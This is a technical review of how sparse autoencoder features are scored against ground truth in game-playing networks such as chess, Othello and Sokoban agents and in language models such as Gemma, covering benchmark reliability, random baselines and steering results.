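The agent is a six-layer transformer that reads the board and up to eight earlier attempts. It learned to try one rule and switch to the other after a rejection. To choose a move, it outputs a column, a row and then a bucket, and the SAE was trained on its activations at those three decision tokens. With $h$ for the activation, $z$ for the feature strengths, $\hat h$ for the reconstruction and $\ell$ for the agent's logits (the raw scores behind its action probabilities), the loss is

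$$\|\hat{h} - h\|_2^2 + \beta \|z\|_1 + \alpha \|G(z) - \ell\|_2^2 .$$

The third term is new. $G$ is a linear map that predicts the agent's logits from the features, and $\alpha$ was 0.1.

For each concept, such as "the agent chose a star", the team selected every feature with a precision of at least 0.8. Recall is the share of true cases in which at least one selected feature fires. Group precision is how often the concept holds when any of them fires.

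| Concepts | Recall | Group precision |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen shape (4) | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Chosen bucket (4) | 1.000 | 0.513 |

The bucket features have perfect recall, but as a group they are wrong almost half the time they fire. If the agent uses the four buckets equally often, a typical group fires on about 49% of decisions, although the agent uses that group's bucket in only 25% of them. Each feature makes few mistakes, but they add up across the group, as in the chess reconstruction example.

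A large set of rare features could also raise the recall without representing anything. A feature that fires on only one sample has a precision of 1 for that sample's shape and bucket, and the dictionary has more than 8,000 features, while the team scored 10,000 samples. The team reports no minimum number of firings, no separate samples for selecting and scoring features, and no baseline from raw neurons or an untrained agent.

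The action loss almost certainly pulls the features towards the bucket labels. The label "chose bucket 2" is a draw from the agent's own bucket probabilities, and the action loss rewards features from which a linear map can predict the logits behind those probabilities. Suppose the information about the bucket lies along one direction with variance $v$, and the logit is $g$ times the position along it. A dictionary that drops this direction adds $v$ to the reconstruction loss and $\alpha g^2 v$ to the weighted action loss. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $g = 10$, the total is $11v$, so even a small weight makes the direction count eleven times as much as it would for reconstruction alone. The actual value of $g$ isn't reported.

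The loss has a weaker pull on shapes because the agent outputs coordinates, not shapes. This could explain the higher recall for buckets, but buckets may instead be easier to read at these tokens. Training the same SAE with $\alpha = 0$ would distinguish between the two explanations, but the report includes no such run.

The extra term is defensible because it uses the agent's logits and not human labels, and someone who wants to explain behaviour has good reason to keep the information that drives it. But the match shouldn't be treated as a discovery, because a test of whether an unsupervised dictionary finds the agent's concepts shouldn't train the dictionary with the agent's actions as a target.

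One feature fires at the start of an episode when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. This fits an agent trying out the second rule before it knows which rule applies. Another fires when the agent puts a square in bucket 2. That move always succeeds, so the feature appears only after the agent has reason to use the first rule. Both features respond to a combination of shape, bucket and situation. The team didn't score any feature against the agent's current belief about the rule, which is what we would most like to read from the features.

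### Facts about the board and facts about the agent

The hidden rule has a right answer, which the experimenter knows. The agent's belief about it can be wrong or undecided, and the rules of the game provide no label for that. The same gap runs through the Sokoban results. Where the targets are is a fact about the board, and one channel matches it with an F1 score of 97.8%. The labels for everything the agent intends have to come from its later behaviour, and the 2024 probes did worse on most of them:

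| What the probe predicts | F1 |
|---|---|
| Direction of future box moves | 86.4% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% |
| Direction of future agent moves | 72.3% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3% |
| Whether the agent is walking in a cycle | 31.0% |

Some of the decline may only reflect rarer concepts. Later behaviour is also an imperfect record of a plan. In one level, the probe indicated a plan to push a box down and right, but the agent later took another route. If the agent did have that plan at the time, the label wrongly counts the probe's correct reading as an error. If the agent abandons one planned push in ten, even a perfect probe would have a precision of only about 90%.

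Value is harder still, because the word could refer to several things. The DRC has an output that estimates future reward. A linear probe on one layer's flattened activation explains 97.7% to 99.7% of that output's variance, and a probe on the average over all squares does nearly as well. Per-cell probes explain between 41.0% and 79.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the whole-board probes count the squares the agent will step on, since each step reduces the reward by 0.1. A per-cell dictionary would have features for the arrows but not for their total.

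That is the value of the agent's situation. Planning also seems to require a value for each competing route, but the 2024 paper looked for such values and found none. It concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search by comparing the values of plans. The 2025 paper, on the same network, says that the strengths in the route channels resemble such values, because the stronger route wins. It also presents the agent as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search.

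The experiments are better evidence that routes compete than that the strengths represent value. In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of completion. The agent took the longer one, although every extra step reduces the reward. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, the agent took the shorter one. It normally prefers short routes because they finish growing first, and the strengths don't record length. The researchers acknowledge this difference from the training reward but still call the strengths a learned value function, and the rules of Sokoban don't determine whether that name is right.

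A maze agent shows how a feature's name can be wrong without anyone noticing. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* studies a policy trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the top right. Some of the policy's channels indicate a path, which leads to the cheese when the cheese is in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, they often show the path to the top right instead. On mazes like those in training, a feature would score nearly the same whether it was named "the way to the cheese" or "the way to the top right", so checking it against the cheese's exact position wouldn't show which of the two it represents.

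## Language models: what stands in for ground truth

An experimenter can test whether "the way to the cheese" correctly describes a feature in a maze-solving agent by moving the cheese. Few concepts in English text can be tested this cleanly, so researchers evaluate language-model dictionaries with substitutes for ground truth. Most often they have another language model describe each feature and then predict where it fires. They also use labels from existing datasets, or generate artificial activations from features they chose themselves.

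### Describing a feature, then predicting it

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical method to score descriptions of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. For each of 200 randomly chosen features, they collected up to 15 of the passages on which it was strongest, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a short description from them. They then assembled 100 test passages for each feature, 50 on which it fired at varying strengths and 50 random ones on which it didn't fire. A separate instance of GPT-4o-mini, given only the description, predicted whether the feature fires on each passage. The score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing gives 0.5.

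Suppose a feature's description is "mentions of watermelon". The second model correctly predicts 46 of the 50 firing passages and misses the other four, in which the feature fired faintly on cucumbers. It also wrongly predicts a firing for one of the 50 non-firing passages. It is right on 46 + 49 = 95 of the 100 passages, for a score of 0.95.

Good dictionaries now average somewhat less than that. Korznikov and colleagues report 0.90 for an SAE with an L0 of 160. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured 0.839 for a widely used public SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on the same model.

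These scores hardly penalise a feature for missing cases. The knight feature from earlier is right 96% of the time when it fires, but it fires on only 96 of the 400 positions with a knight on f3. If there are 40,000 positions in all, a judge who reads every board correctly and uses the description "a knight on f3" will be right on 96% of the positions where the feature fires. The judge will also be right on about 99% of the other 39,900, because only 304 of them have the knight. The description score is then about 0.98, although the feature's F1 against the same concept is 0.38.

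Because the random passages in the test almost never contain the concept, the description "mentions of fruit" would score about as well as "mentions of watermelon". Adding passages about melons and pumpkins would separate the two descriptions, but somebody would have to think of including them.

### Features that miss their own concept

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test how often a feature fails to fire on text that should activate it. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and ask it to write ten similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate the feature, so a watermelon feature that fires on seven of ten new sentences about watermelons scores 0.7. They don't give GPT-4.1-mini a description of the feature. In early trials, adding one made the new text less likely to activate the feature, apparently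 because automatic descriptions are often too general.

They sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. After they removed rare features and features that need a long context, 2,061 remained, and most of these scored well. But of the 1,347 with a description score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. The share across the whole dictionary could be quite different, since the filters removed four fifths of the sample.

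A low score could also mean that the language model wrote poor passages. To check, annotators rated 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their feature, along with passages that had activated it, without knowing which were which. They called 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the others, so most of the failures are due to the features rather than to poor passages.

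Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million, and the decline appeared in all seven SAE types the team tried. Absorption, which is more common in wider dictionaries, would produce this pattern.

Sensitivity resembles recall, but it is measured against whatever pattern the generating model reproduces from the examples. Suppose the knight feature fires only when the king has castled. If the generator includes a castled king every time, the feature scores close to 1, even though it misses three quarters of all knights on f3. If the generator reproduces only the knight, the score drops to about 0.24. The high score would be fair to the feature but would mislead anyone who had labelled it "knight on f3".

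### Borrowed labels and ordinary probes

Some concepts in text come with labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets of texts with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball and whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and passed the last token's activation through an SAE. They then chose the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts, and fitted a linear classifier to the strengths of those features.

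The team compared SAE classifiers with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with SAE classifiers among the options and once without. With 1,024 training examples (or as many as the dataset had, if fewer), they picked an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE classifiers slightly lowered average test performance.

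An SAE is at a disadvantage when data are plentiful because, as Peng and colleagues point out, its reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation. SAEs should help when data are scarce, since a classifier that starts from ready-made concepts has less to learn. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAEs brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

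They also changed the test texts. In one dataset, the task is to identify sentences that contain the phrase "living room". An SAE feature described as "mentions of living rooms" did this with an AUROC of 0.99, which fell to 0.64 when the team translated the sentences into French. The feature doesn't fire on the French phrase, and it is weaker in the 15 other languages they tried than in English. On English data, "mentions of living rooms" and "the English words *living room*" describe the feature equally well, so the usual description test can't show which is right.

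Other features had the wrong descriptions. One separated texts about Italy from texts about other countries with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The labelled dataset made it possible to correct the description. Without the dataset, someone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed the feature.

The labels can be wrong too. One feature fired on sentences that a standard grammar dataset labelled acceptable but that looked ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences from the dataset, and the vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, the single feature agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did. But logistic regression trained on the same faulty labels had also flagged truly ungrammatical sentences, so the labelling errors could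 have been found without an SAE.

How well SAE classifiers compare with ordinary ones depends heavily on the strength of the baseline. In an earlier Anthropic study, SAE classifiers slightly outperformed ordinary ones when both used all the tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on a subset of their datasets. SAE classifiers beat the baselines 2.2% of the time when they used only the last token, and 19.6% of the time when they used each feature's maximum over the text. When the baselines were given a better way to combine tokens, a learned weighting that picks out the relevant ones, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

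These results measure usefulness, and a dictionary could have clean features and still perform worse than a probe trained with labels. In chess and Othello, linear probes also outperform the dictionaries by a wide margin. But the living-room feature shows that some of the gap comes from flaws in the features themselves. The paper suggests repeating the work on board-game models, where the true features are known.

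### SAEBench and its reliability

SAEBench collects several such tests. One builds on the first-letter task described earlier, where a feature for words starting with S did not activate on "short". Others use facts about named entities or the labels of existing datasets.

The entity test, RAVEL, measures whether editing SAE features can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. For example, to change the country of Paris, the researcher encodes the activation at "Paris" with the SAE, replaces some of its feature strengths with those from "Tokyo", and decodes the result back into the model. If the edit succeeds, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how often the targeted attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. A training procedure uses labels to choose which features to swap, so a good score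 doesn't require one feature per attribute.

Two more tests switch features off. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on deliberately skewed data, such as data in which every doctor is male, then switches off the features linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation trains a classifier for each of several professions, switches off the features that matter most to one classifier, and checks that the others keep working.

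Chanin examined six of the suite's tests. To measure noise, he scored one fixed SAE five times with different random seeds. He used the spread to calculate how much the scores of two SAEs, each scored once, must differ before the difference is likely to be real. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Automated description | 0.839 | 0.016 |
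| Best single feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Best single feature, original 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, targeted change only | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

A steady score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin tested the benchmark scores using artificial activations with 16,384 known features, some of which imply others, as "short" implies "starts with S". He trained 35 SAEs on these activations, ranked them by how closely their directions matched those of the known features, and checked whether the benchmark scores produced the same ranking.

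Classifying combinations of known features from 16 SAE features tracked dictionary quality fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.87 when the SAE was wide enough to contain the features involved. Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of about zero at its standard setting. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the known features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When it switched off 500 features, its correlation was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score lower. On real activations, these last two tests also gave lower scores the longer an SAE trained, at least when they removed many features. Chanin advises against using either.

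Even the better tests distinguish poorly between SAEs. On tasks about a single known feature, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. In another experiment, Chanin compared four variants of one SAE design, with three training runs each. Only seven of 34 measurements clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Researchers usually compare small variations like these, so some reported improvements in SAE design may be due to chance.

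The artificial test couldn't evaluate automated description or RAVEL because its known features have no names. Both passed the noise test, but we still don't know whether they are valid, and automated description is the score people most often cite as evidence that features are interpretable.

### Half-random dictionaries

A high score also means little if a worse dictionary gets the same one. The chess and Othello experiments used a network with random weights as the control. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the dictionary. In their first control, the frozen decoder, each feature has a random direction that never changes, and training adjusts only the encoder, which determines when each feature fires. In the frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts the thresholds and directions. In the soft-frozen decoder, directions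 start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

| Test | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Best single feature on labelled data | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The paper's headline is that random baselines match trained SAEs. However, the figures in the right-hand column appear to come mainly from the soft-frozen decoder, which is much less random than it sounds. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 numbers, and the SAE has 73,728 features. If the starting directions are uniformly random, the one nearest to any given concept has a cosine similarity with it of about

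$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 73{,}728}{2{,}304}} \approx 0.10,$$

which is an angle of 84 degrees. The rule lets that feature turn by up to 37 degrees. It can therefore get within 47 degrees of the concept, a cosine similarity of about 0.68. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen SAE has plenty of room to learn.

The stricter controls did worse. At an L0 of 160, the frozen decoder explained 58% of the variance and the frozen encoder 60%. On RAVEL they scored about 0.6, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had description scores above 0.7. The exception was the test on labelled data, where the frozen decoder matched the trained SAE's score of 0.70 in one setting and the frozen encoder reached 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of features, because among tens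 of thousands a few will match any concept by chance.

The result still counts against the tests. A direction 47 degrees away from a concept would fail the 0.8 standard that the team applies elsewhere, yet a dictionary limited to such directions scores almost as well as a fully trained one. By Chanin's thresholds, the 0.03 gap in description scores is probably real, while the 0.03 gap on labelled data could be noise. However, those thresholds come from a different SAE, and Korznikov and colleagues ran the description test only once, on 200 features for each dictionary.

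They also trained SAEs on artificial activations, with 3,200 random directions packed into 100 dimensions and 20 active at a time on average. The SAEs had the right number of features and L0. When all the true features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200. A TopK SAE found 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

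This setting is extreme, with 32 features per dimension and no relations between them, and nobody knows how many concepts per dimension a real language model represents. It does show that an SAE can reconstruct activations reasonably well while missing most of the features they contain, and that rare features are the most likely to be missed.

### Readable features and steering

If features with clear descriptions were also good for steering a model, the description score would be useful despite its faults. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE types and six levels of sparsity. They steered each model by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream while it wrote an answer. A language model then gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept,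 following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any one makes the whole score zero.

The rank correlation between the average description score and the average steering score was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. For two SAEs picked at random, the one with the higher average description score also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of about 50) and disappeared among the densest, but each group has only 15 SAEs.

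Steering with SAE features worked poorly overall, averaging between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2 on the AxBench benchmark. Peng and colleagues report that, in AxBench, asking the model to include the concept and fine-tuning it both worked better than steering with an SAE. Wang and colleagues raised the scores to between 0.29 and 0.40 by choosing features according to how much they change the model's confidence in its next token.

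They then found no relation between an SAE's description score and how much it gained from this selection (−0.07, with an interval that includes zero), and concluded that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the best steering features. The result doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the gain is a percentage of the SAE's original steering score. SAEs with clearer features started with somewhat higher scores, so the same improvement is a smaller percentage gain for them. Correlating description scores with the steering scores after selection would be a more direct test.

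One would expect a weak link, given features such as the one that fires on business competition but pushes the output towards war.

### Concepts that nobody named in advance

Peng and colleagues accept most of the negative results, but they value SAEs for discovering concepts, whereas in probing and steering the researcher supplies the concept.

One example of discovery uses news headlines with a record of how many readers engaged with each. Researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, select the features that predict engagement, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests attract more readers". This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including prompting a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

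Researchers at Anthropic used a related sparse method to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were already active, and the second line did end in "rabbit". The researchers confirmed through interventions that the model had planned the rhyme. To find this with a probe, they would have had to guess "rabbit" in advance.

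Unreliable features do less harm here because the researcher can check a hypothesis without the SAE. To test "protests", for example, anyone can label the headlines that mention protests and see whether they attract more readers. This check will reveal if the feature missed half of those headlines or its description was slightly off.

That is a strong argument for the concepts a dictionary offers, but it doesn't help with the ones it leaves out. Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs to audit language models for undesirable behaviour. An auditor can test any feature they find for such a behaviour, but finding none is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent, especially if SAEs tend to miss rare concepts. The features an SAE offers also depend partly on chance. Chanin cites earlier work in which separate training runs of the same SAE shared only about 30% of their features, so a second run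 may well offer different candidates.

Peng and colleagues mention another objection, that the most important problems may involve known concepts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, responded to the negative results by giving SAE research lower priority. Some evidence on known concepts is positive, and Peng and colleagues are careful not to rule it out.

### Weekdays on a circle, line length on a curve

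All of these tests treat a concept as either present or absent. Othello-GPT's board was awkward for dictionaries because it combines squares with owners, and language models also encode some concepts in ways that don't suit dictionaries. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and do the same with the months of the year. When the researchers changed the position on the circle in two of the models, the answers to questions such as "what day is two days after Monday" changed too.

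A circle takes up two dimensions. If day $d$, numbered from 0 to 6, sits at the angle $2\pi d/7$, its position is

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\right),$$

and adding two days means turning by two sevenths of a full circle. An SAE can still give every day a feature of its own. The reading along Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and lower for the rest. A feature with a threshold just above 0.62 therefore fires on Mondays only.

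Seven such features would pass every test in this section. Their descriptions would be short and accurate, their sensitivity high and their F1 scores perfect. But the list of features would not show that Sunday is next to Monday, or that the model can add days by rotating around a circle. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping SAE features with similar directions and plotting what each group reconstructs together, so the information was in the dictionary, but only in groups of features.

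A quantity that varies smoothly is harder still, because it has no natural list of values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how a language model decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line length, which requires tracking how many characters the current line contains. They found that the model stores this count as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Dictionary features divide the curve into ranges of counts that overlap with their neighbours, and each feature fires over one range.

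The number of such features depends more on the dictionary than on the model. Suppose the code were a circle of radius 1, with features spaced evenly around it. Two neighbouring features can together exactly reconstruct the point on the circle halfway between them, with a sparsity penalty of $1/\cos(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the features.

| Features on the circle | Angle between neighbours | Penalty halfway between them |
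|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.414 |
| 10 | 36° | 1.051 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 1.0005 |

Each extra feature lowers the penalty a little, so a larger dictionary tends to divide the curve into more pieces, and the penalty does not determine a correct number. A feature that fires between 35 and 50 characters can be described accurately even if its boundaries depend on the dictionary's size.

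## Games and language side by side

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have scored the dictionaries of game networks and language models with the same protocol. Karvonen and colleagues, who devised the chess and Othello scores, say that finding a comparable objective measure for natural language is a significant challenge. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) reuses the coverage score, but it compares features with the positions of pieces on a chessboard, which text doesn't have. A language model can in principle describe the features of any network, but the ones Lin and colleagues tried described Leela's features unreliably.

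Two papers come close to a direct comparison. One trains the same types of dictionary on a chess model and a language model but scores the two differently. The other uses the same score for both, but that score measures reconstruction, not whether the features are meaningful.

### One design on chess and on Gemma

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a dictionary that resists feature absorption. A Matryoshka SAE trains several nested dictionaries at once. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The main part of the loss adds up the errors at each size,

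$$\sum_m \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. If "starts with S" is an early feature and "short" a late one, switching off the early feature on the word "short" would leave the small dictionaries with a large error.

This worked well on Gemma 2 2B. With 40 features active on average, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a type without nesting. The Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. The Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction was slightly worse (70% of the variance against 72%), and it took about 50% longer to train. Description scores were about the same.

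On the chess model, the team measured coverage and board reconstruction and found no significant difference between Matryoshka and the ReLU, p-annealing, gated and TopK types. Above an L0 of about 150, Matryoshka did slightly worse. The team's partial explanation is that 150 active features are a large share of the chess model's 512 activation dimensions, 29% compared with 6.5% in Gemma. The team treats the Gemma results as the ones that matter because Gemma is closer to real applications.

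### One reconstruction score for game policies and language models

Xiao and Wilson (2026) study dictionaries trained near a network's last linear layer, the readout, which turns an activation into logits (*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*). A readout amplifies some directions more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error along the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the logits as an equal error along the second. An SAE trained on logits will therefore mostly fit the amplified directions.

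Their method removes the multipliers before training. Write the readout matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the multipliers, and let $\mu$ be the mean activation. The SAE is then trained on

$$r = U V^\top (h - \mu)$$

instead of on the logits. For a fixed set of allowed outputs, $r$ and the logits can be converted into each other, so the comparison changes the weighting of errors and not the information.

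Xiao and Wilson first tested removing the multipliers on synthetic data, with 16 known directions in eight dimensions, two active at a time, and the largest multiplier 100 times the smallest. When they generated the data before applying the multipliers, removing them raised the average similarity between learned and true directions from 0.506 to 0.913. In a separate experiment, they generated the data in the already scaled space, and removing the multipliers lowered the similarity from 0.836 to 0.482. The better method therefore depends on whether the concepts arise before or after scaling, which nobody knows for a real network.

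The game half of the study uses small policies for a bargaining game and for Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. The language half uses three small models on three text-classification datasets. The table shows how much removing the multipliers changed explained variance on average, compared with training on logits.

| Network | Change, measured on logits | Change, measured without multipliers |
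|---|---|---|
| Bargaining policies | +0.034 | – |
| Goofspiel policies | +0.098 | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.006 | +0.022 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.003 | +0.009 |
| SmolLM2-360M | −0.027 | +0.057 |

On the logits, the method helped in both games and hurt in all three language models. An SAE trained on logits should do better than the method when both are evaluated on logits, so the game results are the surprising ones. Short training may explain them, since the bargaining SAEs had only 15 epochs. On a small six-label readout of Qwen2.5, the method's advantage on logits shrank from 0.0198 to 0.0016 when Xiao and Wilson trained for 1,000 epochs instead of 60.

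The study provides little evidence about interpretability in games, because it never checks a feature against the rules or the cards. It checks features against text labels instead, such as the emotion in a message. In all 18 combinations of model, dataset and sparsity, the best raw coordinate classified the texts better than the best SAE feature did on average, by up to 0.18 AUROC.

The clearest success in the steering tests was in language. Steering with features for emotion labels in Qwen2.5 beat the strongest control by 7.7% of the largest gain possible under a limit on side effects, but two later attempts to steer the sentiment of free text failed. In bargaining, steering with the dictionary directions worked almost as well as steering the output directly, but in Goofspiel it had less effect than steering with the best random dictionary.

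### The cases in one table

The next table collects the main results told so far. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Source | What was checked | Labels | Dictionary | Supervised baseline | Untrained or random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Chess: a piece on a square, best single feature | The board | F1 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Chess: all pieces, features combined | The board | F1 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
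| Karvonen and colleagues | Othello: a disc on a square, best single feature | The board | F1 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Othello: all discs, features combined | The board | F1 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Lin and colleagues | Leela: chosen features, square by square | Hand-written rules | F1 1.00 for own pawns, 0.17 for a mate threat | – | – |
| Jiao and colleagues | Maia-2: steering weak play to the best move | Known best move | 42.7% | 82.8% | 16.3% |
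| Taufeeque and colleagues | Sokoban: next move down, left or right | The agent's move | F1 0.76–0.88 | 0.85–0.92 | – |
| Spies and colleagues | Maze text: adding a connection | Path through the altered maze | 35% | – | – |
| Tan and colleagues | Hidden rules: chosen shape | The agent's action | Recall 0.79, precision 0.72 | – | – |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B: description predicts firing | The feature's own activity | 0.90 | – | 0.87 |
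| Korznikov and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B: best single feature | Dataset labels | 0.72 | – | 0.69 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B: classifiers built from features | Dataset labels | Picked on 14 of 113 datasets | Picked on 99 | – |

Only the chess and Othello rows compare a dictionary with both a probe and an untrained network. The baselines in the last column also differ. Gemma's half-random dictionaries can still detect real concepts, so they are much harder to beat than the random-weight networks used for chess and Othello. The Maia-2 baseline randomizes only the choice of features.

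### Four meanings, four answers

If "interpretable" means that a single feature matches a named concept, the scores don't show which domain's features are more interpretable. The chess coverage of 0.48 and the 0.72 for labelled text are on different scales. For example, the knight feature with an F1 of 0.38 detects 24% of the positions with a knight on f3 and gives almost no false alarms. On a test with equal numbers of positions with and without the knight, its accuracy would be (0.24 + 1.00)/2 = 62%, compared with 50% for always answering "no".

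First letters allow a closer comparison, because code can check spelling just as it can check a chessboard. The Gemma feature for words starting with S had an F1 of 0.81, which is higher than the average for chess facts but is one example. The only perfect matches come from Leela, whose input already contains the pieces. In this sense of interpretability, game features therefore look clearly better only when the network's input already contains the concept.

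Using short descriptions, researchers could make sense of 82% of the sampled transcoder features in both the chess model Maia-3 (31 of 38) and the language model Pythia-410M (41 of 50). Neither sample was picked for readability, though the Maia-3 team picked promising layers. The graders and standards differed, and samples this small could hide a difference of ten percentage points or more. Still, if chess features were much easier to describe than text features, these results would probably show some sign of it.

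Game dictionaries do best on completeness, since they can be used to reconstruct most of the board, but only games allow a direct test of it. No one can list everything a language model's activation should contain, so researchers use explained variance instead. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs could explain about 70% of the variance in artificial activations while missing most of the true features. A Matryoshka SAE that explains 70% of the variance in Gemma's activations could therefore include nearly all the important concepts or miss most of them.

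The best single demonstration of control also comes from a game. Switching off Leela's own-pawn feature on one square had almost the same effect as removing the pawn. This kind of check is rarely possible with text, because removing one concept from a sentence changes other things too. Average steering results are modest in both games and language.

### What differs besides the subject

The models in the table differ in size as well as subject. Gemma 2 2B has roughly a hundred times as many parameters as the chess and Othello models, and its activation vectors have 4.5 times as many dimensions. Small networks may not need to pack concepts tightly, which would explain why single neurons in Othello-GPT and single channels in the Sokoban agent are already readable. Comparing a Sokoban agent with a large language model therefore can't show whether size or subject affects interpretability.

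A second difference is training data, which also varies between the two games. The Othello network was trained on random legal moves, and the chess network on human games. People repeat openings, so the same pieces often stand together, and a dictionary can lower its sparsity penalty by merging them into one feature. Random play has fewer such patterns. If this matters, chess should have more merged features, which is consistent with its lower coverage. But chess also has more piece types and a longer list of facts, which could explain the lower coverage too. Training the same dictionaries on the championship Othello network would change the data while keeping the game the same, although that network tracks the board less reliably.

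The number of features per concept varies even more. A dictionary of 8,192 features has about 11 for each of the 768 piece placements in chess and 64 for each of the 128 disc facts in Othello. Nobody knows how many concepts Gemma represents, so a dictionary of 65,536 features for it might have several per concept or fewer than one. This ratio affects comparisons of methods as well as scores. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found clearer differences between SAE types in wider dictionaries, so a chess test with a few thousand features may be too small to show an improvement that matters at 65,536.

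The facts on the chess and Othello lists are also a selected sample, chosen because a short program can check them. The first letters of words are a similarly convenient choice. Representing most of the board facts would also help a network predict legal moves. Nobody knows whether dictionaries represent concepts that are hard to program, such as a weak king position or sarcasm, in the same way.

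Scoring features against a list of known facts also ignores any feature that represents something not on the list. Karvonen and colleagues report that many of their features responded to surface properties of the input, such as particular tokens. Those features may describe the network correctly and still add nothing to coverage. The description test used on language models has the opposite gap, because it scores only the features in the dictionary and does not detect missing concepts.

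An extreme example shows how far the two tests can disagree. Suppose a chess dictionary has 8,192 features, of which 768 detect one piece placement each without error and the other 7,424 are unreadable. Its coverage is 1. If a readable feature gets a description score of 1 and an unreadable one gets 0.5, its average description score is

$$\frac{768 \times 1 + 7{,}424 \times 0.5}{8{,}192} \approx 0.55 .$$

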